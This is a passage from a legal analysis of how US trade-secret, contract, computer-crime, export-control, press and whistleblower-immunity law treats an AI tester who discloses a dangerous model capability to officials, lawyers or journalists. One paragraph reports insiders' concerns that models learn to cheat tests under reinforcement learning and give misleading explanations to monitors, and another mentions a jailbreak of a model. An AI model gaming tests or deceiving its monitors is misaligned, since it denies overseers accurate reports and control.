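Federal law makes some misappropriation a crime, but prosecutors must prove things that a company suing for money need not. To convict someone of theft of trade secrets under section 1832 of the federal criminal code, they must show that the defendant intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The crime covers copying or sending a secret without authorisation as well as stealing it, and carries up to ten years in prison per count. The Congressional Research Service's *Intellectual Property Rights Violations* (2016) describes the crime as theft "for commercial advantage".

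That requirement should usually protect someone who discloses a finding only as a warning. A tester who writes to the attorney general does not intend anyone to make money from the secret. If the tester went to a newspaper, a prosecutor might argue that the paper profits from the scoop, but it would be a strain to say the tester intended that. Selling the finding to a rival would easily fit the statute, and giving it to a rival for free might also fit.

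Economic espionage, under section 1831, is punishable by up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. The defendant must intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government or an organisation it controls, but the section does not expressly require the benefit to be economic. On its face, this could cover a tester who sends secret test results to a foreign government's AI safety institute to help it prepare for the danger. Prosecution may be unlikely, but the tester could not rely on the DTSA's immunity for reports to officials, which covers only federal, state and local ones. An American citizen could not avoid the law by sending the results from abroad, because the chapter also applies to what citizens and permanent residents do overseas.

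Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, was prosecuted for both crimes after he uploaded confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account between May 2022 and spring 2023. Prosecutors said he had been discussing a senior job with a Chinese technology company and later founded his own. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of each crime. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

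On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, far below the maximum, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years in prison, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, and his lawyers wanted home confinement. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard sentencing range was only zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

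State prosecutors can also bring charges. The Digital Media Law Project's *Trade Secrets Law in California* lists two sections of the state's Penal Code that may apply: 499c, on trade-secret theft, and 502, on computer crime.

### Claims that do not need a trade secret

Damages for breaking an enforceable NDA are meant to put the company where it would have been if the employee had kept the promise. California does not allow punitive damages for breach of contract alone, and the company must prove its loss with reasonable certainty, which may be difficult if the main effect of the leak was embarrassment. Legal fees can still be a serious risk, because an NDA may require the employee to pay the company's fees if the company wins. California law then lets the employee recover fees from the company if the employee wins.

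Apple has brought contract claims against Tan and Liu. OpenAI argues that Apple's agreements are unfair because they cover essentially everything nonpublic that an employee learns at Apple.

Computer-access law mainly concerns how the person got the information. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter a computer, or parts of one, without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who may open a file does not break this law by opening it for a bad reason. A tester who reads results with their own login is therefore at much less risk under the Act than one who borrows a colleague's password. Liu's alleged use of a login bug after he left Apple is closer to what the Act forbids, though Apple has not sued him under it.

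California's section 502 is broader. The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Christensen* (2015) that it can cover an insider who logs in with a valid password and then takes or copies data without permission. By copying the prompt file, the tester could therefore violate section 502 but not the federal law.

Copyright protects how something is written, not the facts in it. Reporting that a model helps with biological weapons does not infringe copyright, but publishing the company's source code or a long internal report might. If the company did not register an unpublished work before the infringement began, it cannot claim the statutory damages that make many copyright suits worth bringing. It would have to prove its loss or the infringer's profits, though it could still seek an order to take the material down. American copyright also requires a human author, so code that an AI system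 wrote may have little or no protection.

Export controls can apply even if the company approves of the disclosure. They restrict the transfer of certain goods, software and technology abroad, and giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The rules generally exclude information that is already public. A person who wilfully violates them can be sentenced to up to 20 years in prison, and a safety motive is not a defence.

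In June 2026 the US government imposed such controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were already available to customers. The episode began with the discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak), which Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about. Anthropic refused to withdraw the models voluntarily. When the controls came, it shut off public access worldwide because it could not immediately separate out foreign users or its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department restored Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The department reserved the right to revisit the matter.

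An employee who gave a foreign researcher access to either model in the middle of that month might have broken federal law, though doing the same in July would not have violated those controls. The government can evidently change the rules faster than most staff could learn about the change. But the controls restricted access to the models, and describing a test result is much less likely to count as an export than sharing a copy of the weights or source code.

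### How much the cases say about safety warnings

None of these AI cases involves someone who disclosed a safety finding as a warning. The people accused of taking files were joining a competitor or, in Ding's case, starting one, and the information was mostly about how to build something. A court had little reason to ask whether such secrets had commercial value or whether the public needed to know them, but those might be the main questions in a case about a safety finding. UL's suit against Callington, who gave its documents to *The New York Times*, is a closer comparison, although UL tests consumer products.

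The pattern also reflects what companies use these lawsuits for. California will not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and the comparison on Mondaq describes trade-secret law as one of the few tools left to employers there. Federal trade-secret filings reached a record 1,552 in 2025. An injunction protects very little once someone has told a reporter the whole story, whereas one against a departing engineer may protect years of research.

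The AI cases are more informative about copying. Li, Liu, Tan, Ding and the unnamed OpenAI employee all allegedly moved files to personal accounts or devices, or kept a work laptop, and a jury agreed in Ding's case. The court issued a restraining order against Li before xAI had shown that OpenAI received anything. A tester who keeps test logs on a personal drive as evidence may have a much better reason than Li allegedly had, but the company's computer records would look much the same at an urgent first hearing. A judge might order the files returned before hearing much about why the tester kept them.

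A company may also decide that suing over a safety warning is not worth it. It would have to identify the secret, explain its value to competitors and answer questions from the tester's lawyers about how the company handled the danger. The court can seal the technical details, but probably cannot keep the dispute itself secret. Firing the tester is quicker and does not require proving that anything was a trade secret.

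## What changes when the information is published?

When a news outlet publishes a company's secret, trade-secret law can make the source liable, since the source usually owed the company a duty of secrecy under an NDA or simply as an employee. The outlet usually promised the company nothing, but it can also be liable if it had reason to know that the source was breaking a duty of secrecy. A reporter who prints test results marked "Internal Only" has reason to know that. Judge Lin's reasoning about passive receipt in xAI's case against OpenAI might protect a reporter who only opens an email containing the secret, but not one who publishes it.

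The publisher's main defence is the First Amendment, which limits how far American courts and legislatures can restrict speech. The Supreme Court has never decided how the amendment applies to a journalist who publishes a trade secret, so lawyers usually start from Bartnicki v. Vopper, a case about the broadcast of an illegally intercepted telephone call.

### A recorded telephone call

In 1993 an unknown person recorded a mobile-phone call between Gloria Bartnicki, chief negotiator for a Pennsylvania teachers' union, and Anthony Kane, the union's president, about contract talks with the school board. Kane said that if the board did not improve its offer, they would have to go to board members' homes and "blow off their front porches". The head of a local taxpayers' group found a tape of the call in his mailbox and gave it to Frederick Williams, a radio host known as Frederick Vopper. Williams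 played excerpts on his show after the talks had ended, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bartnicki v. Vopper*. Bartnicki and Kane sued him for damages under wiretapping laws, which forbade people to disclose a call they knew, or had reason to know, had been illegally intercepted. Trade-secret law applies a very similar test to publishers.

In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call. The majority wrote that privacy concerns "give way when balanced against the interest in publishing matters of public importance". According to RCFP, a group that gives journalists legal help, the host won because the media had neither made nor encouraged the recording, the call concerned a public matter, and one of the speakers was proposing something wrongful.

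A publisher of AI test results could not simply rely on this decision, because the majority expressly declined to say whether the same rule would apply to trade secrets. Two of the six justices in the majority, Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, also took a narrower view than the other four, who needed their votes. Breyer wrote that the wiretapping laws themselves promote speech, since people talk more freely when they expect privacy. He joined the majority mainly because of the threat of violence. He noted that the law already lets people reveal some confidences to protect the public, and cited as one example comment c to section 40 of the Restatement, the passage on trade secrets and public safety that might help the tester in San Francisco. This passing reference was not a ruling, but it suggests that a warning about a dangerous model would have interested those two justices more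 than an ordinary business secret.

### Can a court stop publication?

The teachers' negotiators sought damages after the broadcast, but a company that learns of an article before publication would rather have a court block it. Judges call such an order a prior restraint and very rarely allow one against the press, even if they would let the company sue for damages later.

Robert Lane, who had never worked for Ford, ran a website about the carmaker and posted internal documents that unknown employees had given him. Ford accused him of soliciting leaks and offering to sell the documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ford Wins Order to Shut Web Site Over Trade Secrets*. Ford obtained a temporary order against him, but in September 1999 Judge Nancy Edmunds refused to keep the ban on disclosing its documents. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Ford Motor Co.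 v. Lane* (1999) found substantial evidence that Lane had violated Michigan's trade-secret law, but held that an order against publishing the secrets would be an unconstitutional prior restraint. Edmunds also refused to give a website less protection than a national newspaper, as RCFP reports.

Ford did not appeal, so the decision stands, though it does not bind other courts. It also left publishers with some risks. Lane did not contest a ban on infringing Ford's copyrights, which would limit his ability to post whole documents. And not every judge has agreed with Edmunds about trade secrets. In the 1990s, according to RCFP, another judge restrained a trade newsletter after it reported that Adidas planned to change key elements of its running shoes.

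California's leading case is more favourable to companies. Proskauer's *DVD Copy Control Ass’n, Inc. v. Bunner* (2003) recounts that Jon Johansen reverse-engineered the encryption on DVDs and published a program that removed it. Andrew Bunner put the program on his website and refused to take it down, so the association that licensed the encryption sued him, and the trial court ordered him to stop publishing it. An appeal court thought the order was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the California Supreme Court disagreed. *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003) held that a judge could issue such an order if the association was likely to win under trade-secret law.

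Bunner had taken no part in the reverse engineering. His difficulty was that the court did not regard the secrets as a matter of public concern, because people did not need the technical details to argue about whether studios should encrypt DVDs. Stanford's centre for internet law notes that the court called its decision "quite limited" (Stanford CIS, 2003). Justice Carlos Moreno took an even narrower position in *DVD Copy Control Ass'n, Inc. v. Bunner* (Moreno, 2003). He agreed only that the First Amendment does not categorically prohibit these orders, and said appeal courts must review them independently.

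Bunner eventually won. The state's highest court had assumed that the program still contained a trade secret, but in 2004 the appeal court found in *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner* that the encryption method was probably no longer secret by the time the association asked for an order. The program had already spread so widely that an order against one website could not restore the secrecy.

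The 2004 decision gives AI companies a reason to sue quickly. It also gives a newspaper that repeats a widely reported finding a much better defence than the newspaper that published it first. But the court did not say that anything posted online immediately loses protection, so a company might still get an order protecting test prompts that had been on an obscure forum for an hour.

### Two unannounced Apple products

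In November 2004 two websites, Jason O'Grady's PowerPage and AppleInsider, described an audio device that Apple had not announced. Apple sued the unknown leakers but not the websites. To identify the leakers, it demanded the journalists' records, including messages held by PowerPage's email provider. In its brief, Apple (2005) argued that spreading trade secrets was not "a legitimate newsgathering activity" and that the people who ran the sites were not among the journalists whom California law protects.

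A California appeal court ruled unanimously against Apple in *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006). The European Audiovisual Observatory lists three separate reasons for the ruling. A federal privacy law, the Stored Communications Act, barred the email provider from handing over the contents of messages in a civil case. The state's shield law, which protects journalists from having to name sources, covered the websites. The journalists also had a constitutional privilege, which a court can override only after weighing several factors.

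Two of those factors hurt Apple in particular. It had questioned its employees, but not under oath, so it had not exhausted the other ways of finding the leaker. The information was also not very sensitive. The court saw nothing in the articles that would help a competitor build the device, and it thought readers had a legitimate interest in news about a coming product. Apple's case would have been stronger if the websites had published circuit designs.

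Apple's current lawsuit over a product leak names the publisher as a defendant. In April 2025 the YouTuber Jon Prosser showed viewers the redesign of an unreleased iPhone operating system, later called iOS 26. According to AppleInsider's *Apple sues Jon Prosser over iOS 26 leaks*, he used an artist's reconstruction rather than real screenshots, reportedly to protect his source. Apple sued him and Michael Ramacciotti that July for misappropriating trade secrets. Apple alleges, according to ITHome's *苹果与 Jon Prosser 就 iOS 26 泄露案件诉讼安排产生分歧* (2026), that Ramacciotti was staying with an Apple engineer, Ethan Lipnik, and opened Lipnik's development iPhone without permission while Lipnik was out. Apple says he then showed the new features to Prosser over FaceTime, and Prosser recorded the call.

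If Apple can prove that the two men planned this together, Prosser's case will differ from that of the radio host, who received a tape that someone else had made. Apple's evidence includes the men's messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and Prosser's testimony. Prosser admits taking part in the call but denies seeing trade secrets or joining any scheme, according to iPhone in Canada's *Jon Prosser Fires Back at Apple Over Secret iOS 26 Leaks* (2026). In his formal answer, which 9to5Mac published, he says that he did not induce Ramacciotti to show him anything and that Ramacciotti is "completely responsible" for any disclosure.

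According to appgefahren's *Apple gegen Jon Prosser*, Prosser's lawyers also argue that much of the information became public when Apple released the software, and that some of it may never have been secret. The first argument makes it harder for Apple to justify an order protecting features that anyone can now see on a phone. It is a much weaker defense against a claim for damages, because Apple accuses Prosser of revealing the features before release.

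The case has moved slowly. The court clerk entered a default against Prosser in October 2025 because he had not formally responded. MacRumors' *Apple Agrees to Let Jon Prosser Formally Contest iOS 26 Leak Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the two sides later asked the court to set the default aside, with Prosser promising to produce documents. The court agreed on 22 June 2026. In a joint report on 2 December, Apple said he still had not handed over records including his YouTube revenue figures. *Leaker Jon Prosser Seeks Year-Long Delay in Apple's iOS 26 Leaks Lawsuit* (Vegvari, 2026) reports that Apple wants to know whether he profited from the leak. Any profit could count towards damages.

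Apple has proposed a trial on 15 June 2027. MacRumors' *Jon Prosser Pushes for Year-Long Delay in iOS 26 Leaks Case* (2026) reports that Prosser wants about another year because he says he has not had enough time to gather his own evidence. He says he has met his obligations, and he wants the judge to examine Apple's list of secrets privately. According to ITHome, his lawyers say the list is too vague and includes a feature several phone makers have offered for over a decade. As of 4 December the court had approved neither timetable, and it has not decided whether Prosser did anything unlawful.

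### Is a dangerous capability different?

A report that an unreleased model gives expert help with a biological weapon has a stronger claim to public concern than a preview of an iPhone menu. People can wait until launch to see the menu, but they may want to know about the weapon risk earlier, while the company or the government can still do something about it. The danger also makes Breyer's reasons for protecting the radio broadcast more applicable to the report, although a model's ability to cause harm is not the same as a person's threat to do it.

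Axios reported on this kind of danger on 24 November 2026. Citing more than two dozen sources, it said many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable and others wanted training to stop, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The sources had two main worries. One was that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for passing tests, can teach them to cheat. The other was that the models increasingly hid their reasoning, and that the most advanced gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

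Lawmakers treated the report as a public matter almost immediately. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, Representative Greg Casar called for more oversight of AI laboratories and said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz objected to waiting until the following year to act. A company would struggle to persuade a judge that the reported information was purely private, like Bunner's code.

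None of this shows that a source broke the law. An employee's fear about a model is not a trade secret, and neither is a disagreement among colleagues about whether to keep training. Some sources may have had permission to speak, or may have repeated what the companies had already disclosed. A general statement that models hide their reasoning also gives a competitor little to use, though an NDA might still cover it. The report also included a different kind of detail, that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If either company sued over the article, a court would have to consider such details separately.

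The argument from public concern is much weaker for technical instructions. In 1979 the US government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The judge saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear weapons. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court reviewed the order. The case involved a nuclear-secrets law rather than trade-secret law, but the judge's reasoning was close to the California court's view of the DVD program. A newspaper can report that a model helps with biological weapons without printing the prompts that make it do so. Printing them would give up much of the newspaper's best legal argument and may help someone build such a weapon.

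### How companies find the source

The First Amendment protects the source much less than it protects the publisher. When the Supreme Court ruled for the radio host, it did not excuse whoever had recorded the call. The majority reasoned that the normal way to deter illegal interception is to punish the person who did it, not someone who later publishes the result. A company can make the same argument against an employee who leaked to a newspaper.

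In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two Minnesota newspapers had named a political source after their reporters promised him confidentiality, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent him from suing the newspapers, because they had chosen to make the promise. The decision helps sources when reporters break their promises, but an AI company can use similar reasoning to enforce an NDA, because the employee also made a promise.

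Shield laws protect a source indirectly, by letting the journalist refuse to identify them. EFF, the digital-rights group that opposed Apple's demands in the O'Grady case, argues that online journalists often depend on promising confidentiality. California's law bars courts from holding journalists in contempt, and so from jailing or fining them, for refusing to name a source or hand over unpublished material. The right belongs to the journalist, so the source cannot invoke it if the journalist decides to talk. It also protects a publisher less when the publisher is a defendant, because a judge may have ways other than contempt to penalise a party who withholds evidence.

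How well journalists can protect their sources also depends on which court hears the case. Apple brought the O'Grady case in state court, years before the DTSA existed. A company suing under that act today can go to federal court, where federal rules on journalists' sources apply instead of California's shield law. The Ninth Circuit recognises a privilege for journalists in civil cases, but a company can overcome it by showing that the information is clearly relevant to an important issue and that the company has exhausted the reasonable alternatives. Journalists may have even less protection in a criminal investigation. The Supreme Court held in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from testifying before a grand jury.

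A company can often identify a leaker without the journalist's help. It can search its own email and chat systems, check who opened a document and interview those people. It can also mark copies in advance. Elon Musk has said that Tesla once caught a leaker by sending staff apparently identical emails, each with a different pattern of single and double spaces between sentences. The Stored Communications Act keeps a civil litigant from getting the contents of messages from an email provider, but it does not stop the provider from revealing who owns an account.

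Prosser used reconstructed images as a precaution, but this did not protect Lipnik. According to Apple's complaint, someone who saw the recorded call recognised Lipnik's apartment. Apple fired him for failing to secure the phone, even though Apple says Ramacciotti opened it without his permission.

### The tester calls a journalist

Suppose the San Francisco tester tells a reporter in one sentence that the unreleased model gives expert help with a biological weapon, and the reporter publishes it. The reporter has a strong defence because the sentence may not be a trade secret, it concerns a danger to the public, and the reporter did nothing improper to get it. In version A, the article would also expose the company's false public statement.

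The reporter faces more legal risk if they ask the tester to copy the prompt file, because that would probably count as acquiring it by improper means rather than merely receiving it. Ordinary questions about what the tester saw are less risky, but the boundary is uncertain, and the Prosser case may show how one court draws it. If the tester sends the file without being asked, the reporter could use it to check the story without publishing the prompts.

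The tester is in a much worse position than the reporter, even if the article contains only the one sentence. The DTSA's immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists, although European law sometimes protects people who go public. If a court decided the sentence was a trade secret after all, the tester could still try the argument from comment c. The company could also sue under the NDA or fire the tester.

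Anonymity may therefore protect the tester better than any legal defence, but perhaps not for long. Perhaps only a few people know about the finding. A careful reporter will ask the company for comment before publishing, and the company can then check who opened the test results.

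## When does US law excuse telling the government or a lawyer a trade secret?

The tester has much stronger legal protection if they take the finding to a government official or a lawyer instead of a reporter. The DTSA's immunity provision, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), can then shield them from civil and criminal liability under every federal and state trade-secret law. But the immunity has several conditions. One is that the disclosure must concern a suspected violation of law, which may exclude some of the most serious warnings about AI.

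### A remedy for fraud

The immunity closely follows a proposal by Peter Menell, the law professor who later criticised the ruling against Timothy Loftus. Four months before the DTSA became law, he wrote in *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) that companies were increasingly suing whistleblowers and their lawyers for breaking NDAs. Courts sometimes excused a disclosure in the public interest, but employees could not predict whether a court would excuse theirs, and most had never heard of the exception.

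Menell proposed letting employees give trade secrets to people who already have a duty to keep them confidential. Federal officials are accountable for any unauthorised release of a company's trade secrets, and lawyers must protect what their clients tell them, so the government could investigate without competitors learning the secrets. He also wanted every NDA to mention the exception.

Senators Patrick Leahy and Charles Grassley wrote an amendment along these lines. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, endorsed it in December 2015 because companies were threatening whistleblowers with counterclaims, according to Whistleblower Network News' *"Defend Trade Secrets Act" Signed into Law* (2016). The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously backed it in January 2016.

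Since 1996 the federal criminal statute on trade secrets had not applied to reporting a suspected violation to a government body with "lawful authority with respect to that violation". The 2016 amendment removed the lawful-authority requirement and extended the protection to disclosures to lawyers, civil claims and state law.

Menell's examples were Enron, WorldCom and Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. An employee who reports fraud is reporting a suspected violation of law, so this condition did not restrict the whistleblowers he had in mind. It matters much more in AI, where an employee may discover a danger that no law forbids.

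### What the words cover

The immunity protects an "individual". That includes the tester, a former employee or a freelance contractor who attacks models to find their weaknesses, but apparently not an organisation such as METR.

The individual must make the disclosure "in confidence". A letter to the California attorney general's office that asks for confidentiality should satisfy this, but a comment on an agency's public website would not. The official can work for the federal government, a state or a local authority, and choosing the wrong agency does not by itself forfeit the immunity. The statute does not define "official". A member of Congress probably counts, and a technical specialist at a federal agency might, but it would be safer to disclose to someone who is clearly an official.

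The secret may reach the official "directly or indirectly", so a lawyer can pass the documents on, as is common. The employee does not have to have hired the lawyer, or to report to the government after speaking to them. But the employee must disclose the secret "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", so gossiping about work with a friend who is a lawyer is not immune.

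The word "solely" could have made the immunity useless to most whistleblowers, since few people who report their employer have only one motive. Judge J. Philip Calabrese of the Northern District of Ohio avoided that result in *FirstEnergy v. Pircio*, in which an auditor had given a client's files to his lawyer. The companies suggested that the evidence might reveal some other purpose. Calabrese called this speculation, and held that even impure motives would not matter when nobody had alleged that the files went further than the lawyer and the government. His approach seems sensible because it depends mainly on what the employee did with the secret, not on whether they were also angry about being fired.

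The immunity covers disclosing a secret, but not using it for other purposes. Calabrese recounts that in *Sorensen v. Polukoff* (2020), a federal judge in Utah ruled that the defendants were immune for giving material about possible health-care fraud to their lawyer and the Department of Justice, but not for allegedly using it to attract patients and encourage malpractice claims. A tester who reports a finding and then takes the company's test questions to a new job would be in a similar position.

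The employee only has to suspect a violation of law, not prove one, and the statute does not set out how strong the suspicion must be. However, they should be able to say which law they have in mind. In Loftus's case, the judge remarked that the violation Loftus was reporting or investigating "remains unclear".

Under this condition, an employee who finds that a hiring model already in use rejects women can point to discrimination law. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* favours whistleblower protection partly because corporate secrecy hides this kind of bias. But there may be no law to point to if the employee finds that an unreleased model could help someone kill thousands of people.

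The DTSA separately protects someone who includes a trade secret in a complaint or other court document filed under seal, which means the public cannot read it. Read literally, this protection requires a real lawsuit or other proceeding but not a suspected violation of law. Employees who sue for retaliation after reporting a suspected violation may also give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, if they file any document containing it under seal and do not otherwise reveal it without a court order.

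### The notice in the employment contract

Employers must mention the immunity in any employee contract signed or updated after 11 May 2016 that governs trade secrets or other confidential information. The contract may instead refer to a separate policy that explains how to report suspected violations. Employees here include contractors and consultants, so the requirement can cover outsiders whom AI companies pay to test their models.

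The penalty for leaving the notice out is mild. The employer cannot recover exemplary damages or legal fees under the DTSA, but the NDA remains in force and the employer can still sue. It might even ask for similar awards under California's trade-secret law, which the penalty provision does not mention.

An employer can be worse off including the notice than omitting it. Calabrese limited the contract claim against Pircio because Pircio's contract repeated the immunity.

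### Who has to prove it

American courts treat the immunity as an affirmative defence, which means the employee must raise and prove it. That makes it hard to end a case early. The quickest way is a motion to dismiss, but at that stage the judge generally considers only the employer's complaint and the documents attached to it, and assumes that the employer's factual allegations are true. Few employers will include facts showing that the employee only wanted to report a crime.

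In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2016), Judge Timothy Hillman refused to dismiss the trade-secret claim because the available facts did not establish the immunity defence "with certitude". Unum's complaint mostly described security footage of Loftus leaving its office in Worcester, Massachusetts, with boxes, a briefcase and bags of documents, days after the company's lawyers had interviewed him about its claims practices. PacerMonitor lists the case as closed on 24 February 2017, less than three months after the ruling, so Loftus probably never got to prove his immunity at trial.

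A federal court in California reached a similar result in *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018). According to Calabrese's summary, an employee who had complained of sex discrimination used her employer's confidential information in complaints to a state agency. When she learned that the company was investigating her working hours, she forwarded dozens of documents to her personal email and photographed others. The judge refused to dismiss the trade-secret claim because the court papers did not show what she had told the agency or whether she had done so in confidence.

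Pircio did win at this stage, but the companies suing him had, unusually, supplied the basis for his defence. He worked for Clearsulting, a consultancy that advised the energy company FirstEnergy on financial controls. In the summer of 2020, prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives in a corruption case involving a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. Pircio allegedly downloaded 57 FirstEnergy files and gave them to his lawyer, who passed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. When Clearsulting demanded that he delete the files, the lawyer replied in a letter that closely followed the wording of the immunity. The companies attached this letter to their complaint. Calabrese agreed that the immunity is an affirmative defence, but he dismissed both trade-secret claims because the companies' own papers had established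 it.

The immunity is also easier to invoke if the employee has already sued, according to Seyfarth Shaw (2018). In *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), an employee had brought discrimination claims against the drug company Lannett, which demanded documents from her during the exchange of evidence. Her lawyer produced them, and Lannett then brought a claim against her under the DTSA. Mintz (2018) reports that the judge found her immune because she had given the material to her lawyer in confidence. The case is a weak precedent for a whistleblower, though, because she had acquired the documents before the DTSA existed and her lawyer had handed them back to the company that owned them.

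*Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers*, from the law firm Troutman Pepper, advises employers to be "first to court" because the company's complaint limits what the judge can consider on a motion to dismiss. An employer following this advice would presumably also leave the lawyer's letter out of its complaint.

Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* suggests that Loftus might have done better to file a formal answer, which would have put his account before the judge, and then ask for judgment. That would probably not have been enough, because a judge deciding the case on the papers alone normally has to accept the employer's version of any disputed facts.

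Menell proposed a stronger remedy in his CLS Blue Sky Blog article on the Loftus case. Once an employee swears that they gave the documents only to a lawyer or an official, and only to report or investigate a suspected violation, the employer would have to produce concrete evidence to the contrary or lose. This would fit the purpose of the immunity better than Hillman's approach, but the statute does not provide for it, and even Calabrese did not adopt it. The nearest existing equivalent is an early motion for summary judgment, in which the employee submits a sworn statement and the employer must answer with evidence. But the employer can first ask for time to look for that evidence, which could mean months of searching the employee's email and phone.

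All these decisions come from trial courts, and none binds a judge in San Francisco. The tester's lawyer would cite Pircio's case, from Ohio, and the company's lawyer would cite *Bodor*, which at least comes from a federal court in California.

### Copying the evidence

The immunity covers disclosing a secret. Under its last clause, it does not excuse acts that are otherwise unlawful, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means", so employers can still argue that the employee got the documents unlawfully.

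FirstEnergy and Clearsulting made this argument under trade-secret law, alleging that Pircio had acquired the secrets improperly by opening files unrelated to his work, whatever he did with them later. Calabrese rejected it because the DTSA's list of "improper means" does not include exceeding one's permission to view files. He also thought it would make little sense to protect a whistleblower for handing over a document but not for having obtained it.

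He read the clause on unlawful access as preserving claims under other laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Craig (2018) had warned that the immunity did not protect whistleblowers from computer-crime law. The federal computer claim against Pircio failed because, as Clearsulting admitted, he was not a hacker. The tester could still be liable under California's broader computer-crime law.

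Loftus's main difficulty was the claim of conversion, or taking someone else's property, because immunity from trade-secret claims does not cover it. Hillman based his order to hand over the documents on this claim alone, and Loftus's side had conceded that it was at least plausible. The order gave Loftus until the next day to deliver everything to the court, and barred him from giving the documents to any third party without the court's permission. Menell noted that "any third party" presumably included the government, so Loftus, who said he was investigating his employer, now needed a judge's approval to show the evidence to a regulator. But Hillman also had to consider the customers, whose private health information may have been in the boxes.

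An employee who copies documents is in a better position if they take only what they need. The leading warning is *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2011. Mary Cafasso believed that her employer, a defence contractor, was cheating the government. After learning that it was eliminating her job, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of data, or tens of thousands of pages. The company sued her for breaking her confidentiality agreement and won. She argued that public policy should excuse her because she was gathering evidence of fraud. The appeal court did not decide whether such an excuse exists, but said that anyone relying on it would have to explain why taking the documents was reasonably necessary to pursue their claim. Cafasso could not do so because she had copied documents indiscriminately.

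In *Erhart v BofI* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, 2017), Charles Erhart, the bank auditor in San Diego, had a better explanation for much of what he took. He copied audit reports and correspondence with the bank's regulators, which were closely related to the wrongdoing he alleged, but he also copied account lists, wire-transfer details and parts of loan files. He said that the bank had repeatedly told its auditors not to put suspected illegality in writing, and that after his supervisor abruptly resigned, he feared the bank would destroy the records. Erhart had to show that the law protected this copying.

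The way he stored the documents made this harder. He sent files to his personal Gmail account, saved others on his computer and a USB drive, and opened some on his girlfriend's computer because it had software that his lacked. His girlfriend never looked at them, and his mother only briefly opened the spreadsheet of social security numbers he had emailed her. But each extra copy gave the bank another complaint, and he had to account for it years later.

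The prompt file is in some ways easier to justify than Erhart's spreadsheet, because it is a single file, is direct evidence of the danger, and doesn't have to contain anyone's personal data. Copying the whole folder of test results, just in case, would look much more like what Cafasso did, especially if the folder also described how the company trained the model. Storage is a more serious problem than it was for Erhart, because anyone who got into the tester's email could learn how to make the model help with a biological weapon.

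The tester could avoid much of this by copying nothing and instead writing down the file's name, date and location so that an official can demand it from the company. That is the safest course legally, but it depends on the company keeping the file and the official acting in time.

### Applying the immunity to the tester

In version A, the company has publicly denied the result the tester found. The tester can reasonably suspect that the statement breaks a law, perhaps SB 53 or the rules against deceiving customers or investors. So they can give the attorney general's office the finding, the scores and even the prompt file in confidence without liability under trade-secret law. This protection should apply even if the tester also hopes to delay the launch.

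If the suspicion turns out to be wrong because the public statement was about an earlier model and was true, the tester should still be immune. The statute requires only a suspected violation, although a court would probably expect the suspicion to be honest.

The tester could lose much of this advantage by sending the same file to a journalist the next day. That disclosure is not immune, and the company would cite it as evidence that the tester had never acted solely to report a violation. The better view is that the earlier report keeps its immunity, as the report to the Department of Justice did in the Utah case, but the tester might have to defend a lawsuit to prove it.

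In version B, the company has said nothing and has apparently broken no law. The Institute for Law & AI reads the immunity as covering trade secrets only if they concern a violation of the law, and this reading is hard to dispute. The tester could therefore face a trade-secret suit for sending the same prompt file to the same official, even in confidence. Other laws may protect the tester's job if the tester reports a danger, but those laws do not extend this immunity.

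In version B, the one-sentence warning is still fairly safe under trade-secret law because it may not be a trade secret. The tester could give the official that sentence and withhold the details, though an official might reasonably want more before confronting a large company.

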